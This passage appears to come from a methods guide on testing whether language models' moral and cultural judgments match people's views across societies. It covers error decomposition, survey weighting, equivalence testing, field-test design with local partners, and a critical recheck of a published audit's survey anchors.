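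*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) also reports a ceiling of 0.90, for a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviors, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings. For a typical scenario, the models' predictions correlated with the survey across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised this to between 0.26 and 0.40, so noise explains little of the shortfall.

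The ceiling can vary between groups. In the rhythm study, Jacoby and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.9, but only 0.75 and 0.67 for two groups in Botswana, where they had too little time for testing. A poor match with those two groups would be weaker evidence against a model than a poor match with the others.

Comparing a model with an individual person sets too low a standard, because most people's opinions differ from their group's average. Eriksson and colleagues cite an American study in which models estimated everyday norms more accurately than most participants did.

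### Correlation and level

Mohammadi and Papadopoulou tested how well 20 models predict moral views in different countries. Their human data came from the World Values Survey, with 19 behaviors rated in 55 countries, and a 2013 Pew survey, with eight behaviors in 39 countries. For open models, they compared the probability of a sentence such as "In Kenya, divorce is always justifiable" with that of the same sentence ending in "never justifiable". They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for a number instead. The table shows some of the correlations.

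| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | -0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | -0.33 | -0.60 |

These correlations seem to pool all country-behavior pairs. A model can therefore do well by rating stealing as worse than divorce, as people nearly everywhere do, even if its ratings don't reflect how countries differ. The strongly negative result for Llama 2 70B is odd, and may mean that comparing sentence probabilities measured something other than moral views.

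A model's predictions can also correlate highly with human ratings when they are all too high or too low by the same amount. Suppose people in Lagos rate four ways of resisting an arranged marriage, and the average ratings are 3, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. One model predicts 5, 7, 8 and 10. Its correlation with the human ratings is 1, but every prediction is 2 points too high. Another model predicts 4, 4, 7 and 7. Its correlation is lower, at 0.83, but each prediction is only 1 point off and the errors average zero.

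The mean squared error has three parts that separate these problems:

mean squared error = (difference in averages)² + (s₁ - s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 - r)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the model's and the people's ratings. The three parts measure the model's error in level, spread and pattern, in that order. The first model's error of 4 comes entirely from the level, while about nine tenths of the second model's error of 1 comes from the pattern.

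Mohammadi and Papadopoulou also report absolute errors, but they rescaled each open model's scores so that the lowest became -1 and the highest became 1. This removes most of the information about how acceptable a model rated the behaviors overall. A model that rated all 19 behaviors fairly acceptable could end up with the same scores as one that rated them all unacceptable. The large average errors on political violence (0.95) and suicide (0.92) may therefore come partly from the rescaling.

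The human averages are flawed too, because the researchers coded "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. A non-answer therefore counted as stronger disapproval than "never justifiable". If 10% of a country's respondents skip a question and the rest average 5, the country's average drops to 4.5. This coding lowers the averages for the topics people are least willing to discuss.

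Eriksson and colleagues avoided these problems by asking all four models for ratings on the survey's own scale, from -2.5 to 2.5, and by reporting pattern, spread and level separately:

| Model | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Correlation across societies for one scenario | Spread between societies (survey = 1) | Error in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 | -0.32 |
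| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 | -0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 | -0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 | -0.44 |

The models predicted which acts people generally consider worse much better than they predicted which societies object more to a given act. Their ratings also differed less than half as much between societies as people's ratings did, and they rated behavior as less acceptable than people did. Reporting only the first column would have made the models seem to know all 90 cultures well.

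GPT-5's correlation across societies varied by behavior, averaging 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. If so, models might predict views on eloping better than views on how long to wait before answering a proposal.

The survey used convenience samples, and in the average society 70% of participants were students. If students resemble each other across countries, as they did in the rhythm study, the real differences between societies are even larger than in the survey data, and the models underestimate them by more.

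### Adjusting for who took part

When a sample contains too many people of one kind, testers can correct for it with poststratification. They divide people into groups, or strata, calculate the average answer in each, and weight the averages by the strata's sizes in the population:

estimate = Σ Nⱼȳⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Here ȳⱼ is the average answer in stratum j and Nⱼ is the number of people in that stratum in the population, usually from a census.

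Suppose 100 people in Lagos judge the model's advice, of whom 80 are graduates. The advice seems reasonable to 70% of the graduates and 40% of the others, so the raw figure is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40, or 64%. If only a quarter of the city's adults are graduates, weighting the answers to match the population gives 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 40, or 47.5%. This adjustment moves the result from above a 60% threshold to below it.

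The adjusted figure is much less precise, because three quarters of its weight comes from 20 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 64%, so the true share of adults who would accept the advice could plausibly be 60%. Recruiting more non-graduates would be better than weighting the few who took part.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A causal inference framework for poststratification*, set out three conditions for the method to work. Within each stratum, whether people take part must not depend on their answer. Every stratum must include at least one participant. And taking part must not change their answer. The first condition is the hardest to meet. If non-graduates who join online studies are unusually independent of their families, weighting them more heavily will not make them represent other non-graduates.

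Testers may also want to apply a result to a population separate from the one they sampled. *Transporting* calls this transporting a result, and distinguishes it from generalizing to a population that includes the sample. Testers would have to transport the result of a Lagos survey to support a claim about Kano, a mostly Muslim city in northern Nigeria.

Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022) proposed a causal framework for this kind of problem in cross-cultural research. As *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* explains it, researchers first define exactly what they want to know and about which population, such as the share of all adults in Kano who would find the advice reasonable. They then draw a diagram of what causes the answers and add "selection nodes" to mark where the populations differ. An arrow from a selection node to education, for example, means that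 the two cities differ in education.

*Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* gives the rule for reading such a diagram. If measured variables block every path from the selection nodes to the outcome, researchers can apply the result to the new population by reweighting it to match that population's mix of those variables. If Lagos and Kano differed only in education, and 10% of adults in Kano were graduates, the estimate for Kano would be 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40%, or 43%.

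But religion may also affect how people judge a refusal, even among those with the same education. The diagram then needs another path, from a selection node through religion to the answer, which adjusting for education does not block. Testers could measure religion and adjust for it too, if the Lagos sample includes enough Muslims. If people in Kano judge refusals differently for reasons nobody has measured, reweighting the Lagos sample will not help, and testers have to collect answers in Kano.

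### Showing that a difference is small

A judgment generalizes if there is no large difference between groups. A nonsignificant difference does not establish this, because small studies often miss large differences. Testers need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and then show that the real one is smaller.

Suppose they set this margin at 10 percentage points, and 66% of people in Boston and 62% in Lagos find the advice reasonable. An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one of whether Boston's percentage is at least 10 points higher and one of whether Lagos's is. At the 5% level, the tests rule out both possibilities exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between -10 and 10 points. The table shows the results for different sample sizes.

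| People per city | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test | Difference shown to be under 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | -3.9 to 11.9 | Not significant (p = .40) | No |
| 800 | 0.1 to 7.9 | Not significant (p = .10) | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1.5 to 6.5 | Significant (p = .008) | Yes |

With 200 people per city, the testers could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though acceptance in Lagos might be almost 12 points lower. With 2,000 people per city, the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter by the standard they chose.

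The problem in the first row also affects the rhythm study's comparison of younger and older online participants. For the difference between the two age groups, Jacoby and colleagues report 95% intervals of -0.03 to 0.06 in the United States, -0.07 to 0.05 in India and -0.09 to 0.10 in Brazil. All three intervals include 0.039, the difference between students and non-students on a similar measure, so an age effect of that size remains possible in each country. The analysis limited to people aged 20 to 40 is better evidence that age did not cause the student effect.

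The margin should depend on what matters to users. A drop of 10 points might be tolerable for advice on wedding gifts but not for advice on leaving a violent husband. Testers should register the margin with the rest of the design, since almost any result is "equivalent" if the margin is wide enough. Eriksson and colleagues registered a similar rule for the opposite claim, that models understate differences between societies. They would conclude this only if the whole 95% interval for the relative spread was below 1. A rule for showing that a model gets the spread right might require the whole interval to lie between 0.8 and 1.25.

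A claim that a result holds in each of twelve countries is harder to establish. If a study has a 90% chance of success in each country, and the results are independent, it will succeed in all twelve only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). A study meant to support such a claim therefore needs a larger sample in each country than a single-country study would.

### The average group and the worst-served group

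A model can predict well on average across groups and still do badly in one of them. After removing errors in overall level, Eriksson and colleagues found that GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 0.60 points in the society it predicted best and 1.34 in the one it predicted worst. A developer who compares two models only by their averages could choose the one that does much worse in some countries. Reports should therefore give both the average and the result for the worst country, since a claim that advice is acceptable in every country depends on the latter.

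The worst result is also the one most likely to be a fluke. Among twelve countries, the lowest score will often belong to one with few participants and bad luck. Multilevel models deal with this by pulling each country's result towards the overall average, with a stronger pull for smaller samples:

estimate = w × country average + (1 - w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true averages between countries, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers within a country, and n is the number of people. Suppose acceptance averages 70%, countries typically differ from this by 8 points (τ = 8), and σ is about 46 points for yes-or-no answers. If 44% of 25 people in one country accept the advice, w is 0.43 and the estimate is 59%. If the 44% came from 400 people, w would be 0.92 and the estimate 46%.

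Pulling each group's estimate toward the overall mean makes the worst group's figure more trustworthy on average, but it can hide a group that really is exceptional. If a small sample of Tsimane' villagers were pooled this way with city dwellers who like consonant chords, the villagers would seem to like those chords more than they do. Testers should show the unadjusted figure and the sample size next to the estimate.

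### Items, countries and languages together

A multilevel model can also separate several sources of variation at once. For ratings of advice, it might be:

rating = μ + item + country + language + (item × country) + person + noise

μ is the overall average, and each other term is a deviation from it. The model estimates how much each kind of deviation varies. If the country term varies a lot, people in some countries rate the model's advice higher in general. If the item × country term varies a lot, countries disagree about particular pieces of advice, such as whether to refuse the match. Countries could have identical averages and still reject different advice, which only the item × country term would show. For yes-or-no answers, the same terms predict the log-odds of accepting. Adding a term for region helps with the lack of independence between neighboring countries.

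Including items matters because testers want to draw conclusions about advice in general, not just about the dilemmas they happened to write. Ten questions about marriage are also less informative than ten about different subjects. For example, Eriksson and colleagues estimated how much GPT-5 compressed the differences between societies. Their 95% interval was 0.42 to 0.57 when they treated the 150 scenarios as independent, but it widened to 0.38 to 0.62 when they treated the 15 behaviors as the units and kept all the scenarios for each behavior together.

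A statistical model can separate the effects of language and country only if the test varies them independently. If testers use only Portuguese for Brazil and only Turkish for Turkey, any difference could come from the language or the country. Eriksson and colleagues therefore asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in the languages of all four. When they asked GPT-5.4 about each country in its own language, the differences between its predictions were 0.75 times as large as those in the survey, up from 0.36 in English. When they used one of the four languages for all the countries, the ratio, averaged over the four languages, was no higher than in English. The extra variation therefore came from changing the language between countries, and it did not clearly match the real differences. A tester who had used only local languages might have mistaken it for knowledge of the four cultures.

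The model also makes poststratification possible when some strata are very small. Testers use it to estimate acceptance for each combination of country, education and age, then weight the estimates with census figures. The estimate for non-graduates in Lagos would no longer depend only on the 20 people sampled there, because it would also use answers from non-graduates elsewhere. That helps only if education has a similar effect on acceptance in other countries. The model can allow the effect to vary by country, but then answers from other countries contribute less to the Lagos estimate.

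## Testing a model's judgments with people in the field

No existing survey can show whether people in Lagos would find a model's advice on the arranged marriage reasonable, because surveys ask about general subjects and people's acceptance depends on the particular advice and the reasons given for it. Even finding a related survey question is hard. When GPT-4o and Jeripity Venkata each matched the dilemma to a question in the World Values Survey, one chose a question on obedience and the other chose one on divorce. Answers about divorce could support either side of the dilemma, since someone who thinks divorce is wrong might want the user to trust the family's choice, or might think it all the more important to refuse an unwanted spouse.

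*EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with moral surveys. The correlation with survey responses was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.21 lower elsewhere, and the study concluded that closing the gap requires partnership with communities around the world. Testers therefore have to ask people directly. Ethnomusicologists have long warned about what can go wrong when outsiders do this.

### The objection to looking for universals

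*Toward a New Comparative Musicology* (Savage and Brown, 2013) called for a revival of worldwide comparisons of music. Savage's group had already developed a method for classifying songs by structural features, such as rhythm and melody. It left out vocal qualities, such as raspiness, which are harder to code reliably. *On Not Losing Heart* (Clarke, 2014) objected that this favors what Western notation can record and discards what most clearly distinguishes one culture's singing from another's. By analogy, a model's advice is easy to score for individualism, but someone in Lagos might care more about whether it shows respect for parents.

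Clarke also doubts that comparison can be politically neutral, because it can expose conflicts between cultures that researchers then have to take a position on. For example, if most men in a village reject the advice that a daughter may refuse a husband, testers have to decide whether their rejection counts against the advice.

In *What's not music, but feels like music to you?* (2021), the musician and scholar Vijay Iyer argues that "music" is not a stable category. For instance, Mehr's group excludes the rhythmic chanting that coordinates rowers, while Savage's group includes dance. When Iyer asked the title question on Twitter, the answers included the ocean, washing machines and "People being insulted in Yoruba." The category "moral" may be just as unstable. People in a Yoruba village could see how to greet an elder as a moral question, while people in Boston see it as a matter of manners.

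In Inside Science's *Music May Really Be a Universal Language* (2019), the ethnomusicologist David Novak criticized the song study by Mehr's team for its Western perspective. Nearly 30,000 online volunteers and a panel of experts had classified the recordings, but none of them came from the societies whose songs they heard. Novak pointed out that a love song sung sarcastically may no longer work as a love song. Misclassifying such songs would mostly blur the differences between kinds of song and make a pattern harder to find. The listeners' background is a more serious problem because it could create a false pattern. The experts heard almost every song as having a key, which may reflect the songs or the music the experts grew up with.

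Savage agreed with the study's general conclusions but noted that none of its 19 authors was an ethnomusicologist. Singh and Mehr replied that they had built on ethnomusicologists' work and acknowledged them in the paper. This only partly answers Savage, because using people's writings does not give them a say in how a study is designed.

Savage and Brown accept that comparison is difficult, that early researchers neglected meaning, and that the field began in a period of scientific racism. They see these problems as reasons to do comparison better. They also note that scholars often propose broad theories about humanity with little data from other cultures. If nobody compares cultures, those theories go unchallenged. In *Book/essay publication*, a 2026 announcement of the book *Comparative musicology*, Savage calls for a field that combines statistics with anthropologists' methods and "uplifts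 traditionally marginalised voices."

The exceptions described earlier support this reply. Only a comparison could show that Tsimane' villagers lacked Americans' preference for consonant chords. Findings about the Northern Aché also contradicted a view that Manvir Singh's own research had supported, as he acknowledges in ASU News. The case for comparison is arguably stronger for language models, because they already give advice in Lagos, and leaving that advice untested would not protect anyone from its Western assumptions.

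Some objections would remain even with better categories. According to *Indigenous rights-based approaches to decolonising research methodologies in settler colonial contexts*, Indigenous people should have full control over data about themselves, and analysis within a community should come before comparison with others. A test of acceptance can respect both principles, because a community can find out whether 60% of its own adults consider the advice reasonable without letting anyone rank it against Boston.

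### Working with local partners

In 2020, Jacoby and colleagues published recommendations that address many of these criticisms. The first is that researchers should check that a concept makes sense locally before they measure it, and have cultural insiders help choose the examples. When the anthropologist David McAllester asked Navajo adults about their aesthetic responses to music, for instance, they thought he was asking about their health.

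They warn against using nationality as shorthand for culture, since one person can belong to several cultures and a single city can contain many. Researchers should state what they mean by a culture and redraw their groups if fieldwork shows the original ones were wrong.

They point out that rating scales assume people naturally place things between two extremes, which is not true everywhere. They suggest scales with three or four steps, each with its own label or picture, along with a control experiment and a pilot designed with local experts.

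The ethical recommendations address what communities get back from researchers who build careers on their answers. Study participants should receive fair pay and see the results, and local colleagues should be co-authors or be credited by name. The recommendations came from a meeting in Frankfurt whose attendees were mostly white and from elite Western universities, and the group debated whether to publish before hearing from a wider range of people.

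Savage, Jacoby, Margulis and colleagues (2023) later tried to correct this in *The Science-Music Borderlands*, giving 14 recommendations for lasting and equal collaborations. They admit that their own symposium broke two of them, because three white researchers organized it and everyone had to speak English.

Their main advice is to involve communities before the goals are set. A partner who joins later may have little to do except approve the translation. Researchers also have to watch for local hierarchies, for example by not studying lower-caste musicians only through higher-caste collaborators. A test about marriage could have two partners in each place, such as a religious congregation and an organization that helps women leave forced marriages. Either might choose dilemmas that favor its own view.

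The right reward depends on the person. A scientist may want to be a co-author, while a musician may prefer a fee or a good video for publicity. The rhythm study had 34 authors from 15 countries, and its acknowledgments list 51 other people and organizations by name. Every site used the same equipment and protocol, but local researchers made some decisions about translation and sampling. Another study, described in Undark's *including globally diverse groups improves music research* (2024), was developed jointly by 75 researchers with 55 native languages.

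Savage and colleagues note that individual consent may mean little where people defer to a leader or decide as a group. Asking only the head of a household would be a particular problem in a study of marriage, because the daughter's opinion may matter most. Testers should get the community's permission and then ask each person privately.

All this costs money. Researchers on one international infant research project learned only after they had their funding that many collaborators owed their universities about $500 each for ethical review. Leaving rights until late also causes delays. *The Global Jukebox*, an online archive of songs, will stream recordings from Indigenous groups in North America and Australia only with each community's agreement. About 1,000 of its roughly 6,000 recordings still need such agreements. The organization behind the archive has returned recordings to more than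 50 communities, artists' descendants and national libraries, and pays royalties to artists' estates.

### Recent tests of AI with people outside the West

Few of the studies from 2025 and 2026 that involved people in the field concern value judgments. One of the most thorough, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), is about health instead. The researchers worked in India with five civil-society organizations, most of which had already offered chatbots to the public. The organizations had little time and received no payment, so the researchers asked only for short interviews about what people want to know and what makes an answer good.

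Karya, an Indian organization that provides digital work to people with few opportunities, recruited 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They wrote 810 questions for 10 rupees each. Some were close to moral dilemmas, such as what to do when older women in the family recommend one thing and the hospital another. Twenty-three people, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged answers from Sarvam-M, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B for 20 rupees each. They explained each rating in a voice note.

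GPT-4o and Sarvam-M also judged the answers. Their scores correlated with each other at about 0.40 but with the human scores at only about 0.13. People preferred Qwen3's answers overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's. The weak correlation with human scores may come partly from noise in the human ratings and partly from the model judges giving nearly everything a high score.

The people who wrote the questions were 19 to 36 years old, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly, so the study provides little evidence about older villagers. It had no reference answers, and the raters judged accuracy by general knowledge, so they could have accepted convincing but wrong medical advice. *UPDESH* (2025) used the same procedure to collect 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages, including legal questions about family and marriage. These would be a good starting point for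 a test of values.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had representatives of five African communities rate stories written by AI. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.88 for the Luo but only 0.28 for the AmaXhosa. Disagreement among the raters can't easily explain this gap, because the Luo raters agreed with one another about as much as the AmaXhosa raters did. A developer who had checked GPT-5.5 only against Luo raters would have greatly overestimated how well its ratings matched those of the AmaXhosa.

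The human evaluation by Agarwal and colleagues dealt more directly with values, but it did not ask whether people accepted the responses. It also used only the 36 prompts on which the researchers' automated scores for the two models differed most. This made differences easier to see, but we can't tell from the result how often people would notice a difference in ordinary use.

*CuBEs* (2026) tested model behavior in contexts from 12 English-speaking countries. To choose a judge from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, it measured how often each agreed with the majority of annotators from different cultures. Using a majority label is reasonable for choosing a judge, but it hides the disagreement between cultures that a test of acceptance needs to detect.

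### A field test of advice

The design proposed below combines practices from both fields but is not an established method. Suppose testers want to know whether a model's advice on family decisions is acceptable to the four groups suggested earlier: students in Lagos, Yoruba-speaking farmers, students in Boston and Hasidic families in Brooklyn.

1. Two local partners per group collect dilemmas from residents and choose six, which makes 24 in all. Translators prepare each one for the other groups.
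2. Residents of each group name six people they would go to for advice, such as an aunt, a rabbi or a teacher. Each of these advisers answers four of the dilemmas.
3. Testers give all 24 dilemmas to the model in the listeners' language, keep its first answer to each, and record the model version and date.
4. An editor shortens all the advice to about 100 words and removes anything that reveals the source. A local speaker reads it aloud for a recording.
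5. Each listener hears six dilemmas, each followed by the model's advice and the local adviser's in random order.
6. The listener rates both on a four-step scale from "very reasonable" to "not at all reasonable" and explains each rating aloud.
7. At the end, the listener guesses which advice came from a machine.

Testers should tell listeners at the start that some of the advice comes from a machine, but not which pieces. Listeners should wear headphones, as in the chord experiment, so that neither the interviewer nor a relative can hear what they are rating. Testers should also include the comprehension checks described earlier and some advice that everyone in a pilot rejected.

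Half the listeners should say what they would advise before they hear any advice. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 adults, found that talking with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini temporarily shifted people's stated values towards a personal focus. Recording people's own views first avoids this influence and shows whether they can accept advice they disagree with. But people who have just stated a view may defend it, so the other half should give their views after hearing the advice.

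Raters' guesses about who wrote the advice show whether hiding the source worked. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), 18 raters thought a human wrote GPT-4's legal advice, and 16 correctly identified the human expert's. The expert's advice scored lower than every model's. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) also recorded how AI-generated each piece of well-being advice seemed. If people who think a piece of advice came from a machine rate it lower, they may be prejudiced against machines, or they may assume that bad advice came from one. Asking for the guess last at least keeps the question from influencing the ratings.

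With 200 listeners per group, 50 people in each group would judge each dilemma. If an interview takes an hour and two interviewers do four a day each, the fieldwork takes 25 working days. Let n be the number of listeners, k the number of dilemmas each one hears, and d the total number of dilemmas. If p is the share of ratings that accept the advice, its standard error is roughly:

√( p(1 - p)(1 + (k - 1)ρ) / (nk) + s²/d )

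Here ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person, and s is the standard deviation of acceptance rates across dilemmas. If p is 70%, ρ is 0.3 and s is 15 percentage points, the standard error is 3.7 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 77%. Doubling the number of listeners would narrow the margin of error only from 7.3 points to 6.7, while doubling the number of dilemmas would narrow it to 5.9, even if each person still heard six. These values of ρ and s are guesses, and estimates from a pilot should replace them.

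Testers should register what counts as success before the first interview. They might count the top two steps of the scale as acceptance and require the whole interval for the acceptance rate to be above 60% in each group. They could also require the model's acceptance rate to be less than 10 percentage points below the local advisers'. The table shows possible results for one group, using invented figures.

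| Accept the model's advice | Accept the local advice | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 78% | The model's advice is acceptable in this group |
| 40% | 80% | The model's judgments do not hold up here |
| 40% | 42% | The dilemmas divide the group, or the format does not suit it |
| 78% | 50% | The model's advice is acceptable, and the advisers were poor or less fluent |

If listeners fail the control items, none of these conclusions follows.

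The recorded explanations help show why people reject advice. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a model judge that accepted an answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while a human evaluator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the action. In the marriage test, listeners in Lagos might agree that the user can refuse but object that the advice never mentions the parents. A developer could address that objection without changing the verdict.

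Testers should also report results separately for the people who would have to live with the advice. If 70% of a village rejects it but most unmarried young women accept it, the overall figure mainly reflects the views of people whose own marriages are not at stake.

People can accept advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither the AI's advice nor the human's changed what they did with the money.

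Testers and partners also have to agree in advance on who can publish the results. Without a veto over publication, a community does not control its own data, but a veto may keep unwelcome findings from being published. One compromise is to let the community decide whether outsiders can name it or hear its recordings, while both sides commit to publishing the overall figures whatever they are.

A new model may replace the tested one within months. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) suggests that local universities and civil-society organizations maintain small collections of prompts and norms, and that developers check each new model with a small group of people as well as with large surveys. For the marriage test, partners could keep the dilemmas and the local advice, and invite perhaps 50 listeners back to judge each new model. With so few people, this smaller test would detect only large changes,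 but it could show when another full test is worth running.

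## Checking a published evaluation: advice for users in ten countries

The arranged marriage dilemma comes from an audit that Jeripity Venkata published in April 2026. The audit is good to practice on because it gives enough detail for readers to recalculate its main results, and the recalculated results do not support several of its conclusions.

### How the audit worked

Jeripity Venkata wrote ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" Besides the arranged marriage, they were about leaving a degree the parents chose, keeping a job after marriage, challenging a manager, ending an unhappy marriage, moving abroad as the eldest child, seeing a therapist against the family's wishes, missing a religious event for work, questioning a doctor, and reporting a relative who is harming others.

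Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the dilemmas in early 2026. The users came from the United States, Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany and Japan. The audit varied the language of the message separately from a sentence such as "I am from India":

| Condition | Language | States the country? | Countries | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
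| 1 | English | No | United States | 4.23 |
| 2 | Local | No | The other nine | 3.94 |
| 3 | Local | Yes | The other nine | 3.74 |
| 4 | English | Yes | The other nine | 3.71 |

This produced 840 answers. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each one from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit used the average. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.575, so their average has a reliability of about 0.73 by the Spearman–Brown formula. That figure does not measure any bias the judges share.

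Jeripity Venkata then matched each dilemma to one question in the World Values Survey, rescaled each country's average answer to run from 1 to 5, and subtracted this anchor from the advice score. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the survey suggests people in that country are.

The average gap was +0.76, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Nigeria had the largest gap, +1.85, and Japan had the only negative one, -0.43. Jeripity Venkata attributes Japan's negative gap to outdated stereotypes of the country. When users stated their country, writing in the local language instead of English lowered Claude's score by 0.144 and raised Gemini's by 0.139. GPT-5.4's score did not change significantly.

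The audit does several things well. It collects open-ended advice instead of questionnaire answers, and it varies language and stated country separately, a clear improvement on changing both at once. Jeripity Venkata names the exact model versions, prints the dilemmas and the judges' instructions, releases the data and code, and acknowledges that the study used few dilemmas, machine translation and no human raters.

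### What the anchors measure

The audit identifies its five survey questions by number. In the questionnaire of the World Values Survey, four of those numbers belong to questions on other subjects:

| Dilemmas | Number | Subject according to the audit | Subject in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, manager, doctor | Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Job after marriage | Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
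| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Moving abroad, reporting a relative | Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Therapist, religious event | Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion |

In the catalog of IHSN, a network that shares survey data, the variable list for Japan also gives respect for authority as the subject of Q45.

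The audit seems to have judged advice about marriage by people's opinions of authority, though it could have used the right answers and printed the wrong question numbers. If Q45 measured acceptance of divorce, the anchors would mean that Germans (2.35) and Americans (2.10) are less accepting of it than Indians (2.39), which is hard to believe. The anchors fit respect for authority much better. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for Japan, 81% of respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing, and Japan's anchor is 5.00. In the World Values Survey (2024) file for Nigeria, 91% called it a good thing, and Nigeria's anchor is 1.00.

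Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o match the dilemmas to survey topics independently, and it agreed on seven of the ten. But GPT-4o had to choose from the same five topics, so this check could not show that a better question existed or that the numbers were wrong.

The conversion to a common scale has a problem too. The audit gives this formula, where x is a country's average answer and the minimum and maximum are the ends of the response scale:

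anchor = 1 + 4 × (x - minimum) / (maximum - minimum)

Under this formula, an anchor of 5.00 would require every respondent in Japan to choose the last option. Their actual average was 2.79 on a scale from 1 to 3, which gives 4.59. Nigeria's anchor should be 1.20. For confidence in universities, the World Values Survey (2023) file for Germany gives 2.30, while the audit has 2.09. The audit most likely stretched the scale until the most extreme countries reached 1 and 5.

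Correcting the marriage anchors for these two countries would change their overall gaps only slightly, to -0.35 for Japan and +1.81 for Nigeria. The larger problem is that the two scales have no common unit. A judge's 5 means the advice is strongly individualist, while an anchor of 5 seems to mean a country is at one end of a ranking. Nobody can therefore say whether a difference of +0.76 between them is large or small.

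Some results for single dilemmas are odd. Suppose a model tells a student to leave the degree their parents chose, and the judges score this advice 4. The gap is +3.00 for a Chinese student and -1.00 for a Mexican one, apparently because Chinese respondents trust their government and Mexican respondents do not. Japan's anchor is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those four could count as too individualist for a Japanese user.

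The survey has better questions, such as Q17 on obedience in children, Q38 on the duty to care for parents and Q185 on whether divorce is justifiable. But none of them covers whether someone should refuse a suitable match, and comparing countries on them would still require measurement invariance.

### A model that ignores the country

One way to test the country results is to imagine a model that pays no attention to where users live. The average score in the audit was about 3.8, so the last column below shows the gaps if every answer had scored exactly that. The other columns come from the appendix, with each anchor weighted by the number of dilemmas that used it. (Rounding makes some gaps differ slightly from the published ones.)

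| Country | Average anchor | Average advice score | Gap | Gap if every answer scored 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.86 | +1.75 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.19 | +1.04 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.16 | +1.31 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.89 | +0.56 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 | +1.58 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.70 | +0.29 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 | +0.22 |
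| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.54 | +0.46 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | -0.43 | -0.31 |

The imaginary model reproduces both the large gap for Nigeria and the reversal for Japan. The exact score hardly matters, since at 3.6 the gaps would still be +1.55 and -0.51. Subtracting a low anchor from almost any score would produce this pattern, which Jeripity Venkata takes as evidence that the models push harder in the wrong direction the further a society is from Western individualism.

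The table also contradicts the statement that the gap is largest for Nigeria and India, since Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. Indian users received the least individualist advice, with an average close to 3, the midpoint, which the judges' instructions define as "balanced."

Japanese users received nearly the same advice as Chinese and Mexican users. Japan is unusual because of its anchor. Adding "I am from Japan" to an English message lowered the average score from 4.23 to 3.50, and naming China or Mexico instead also lowered it to 3.50. The drop for Japan may still reflect a stereotype, but a tester would have to know what Japanese people would advise before calling it one.

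When Jeripity Venkata left out the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, Japan's gap widened to -0.48, so those three did not cause the reversal. But the test kept the two dilemmas that use the importance of religion, where Japan's anchor is also 5.00.

### Language and stated country

Nigeria has the largest gap, but the audit could not test the effect of language separately there because Nigerian users wrote in English in every condition. Their message without a stated country was therefore identical to the American one. A third of the Nigerian answers were replies to this message, which did not indicate that the user was Nigerian, yet the audit counted them as about 2.1 points too individualist for Nigeria. Without them, Nigeria's gap falls to about +1.72. A version in Yoruba or Hausa would have made the language test possible.

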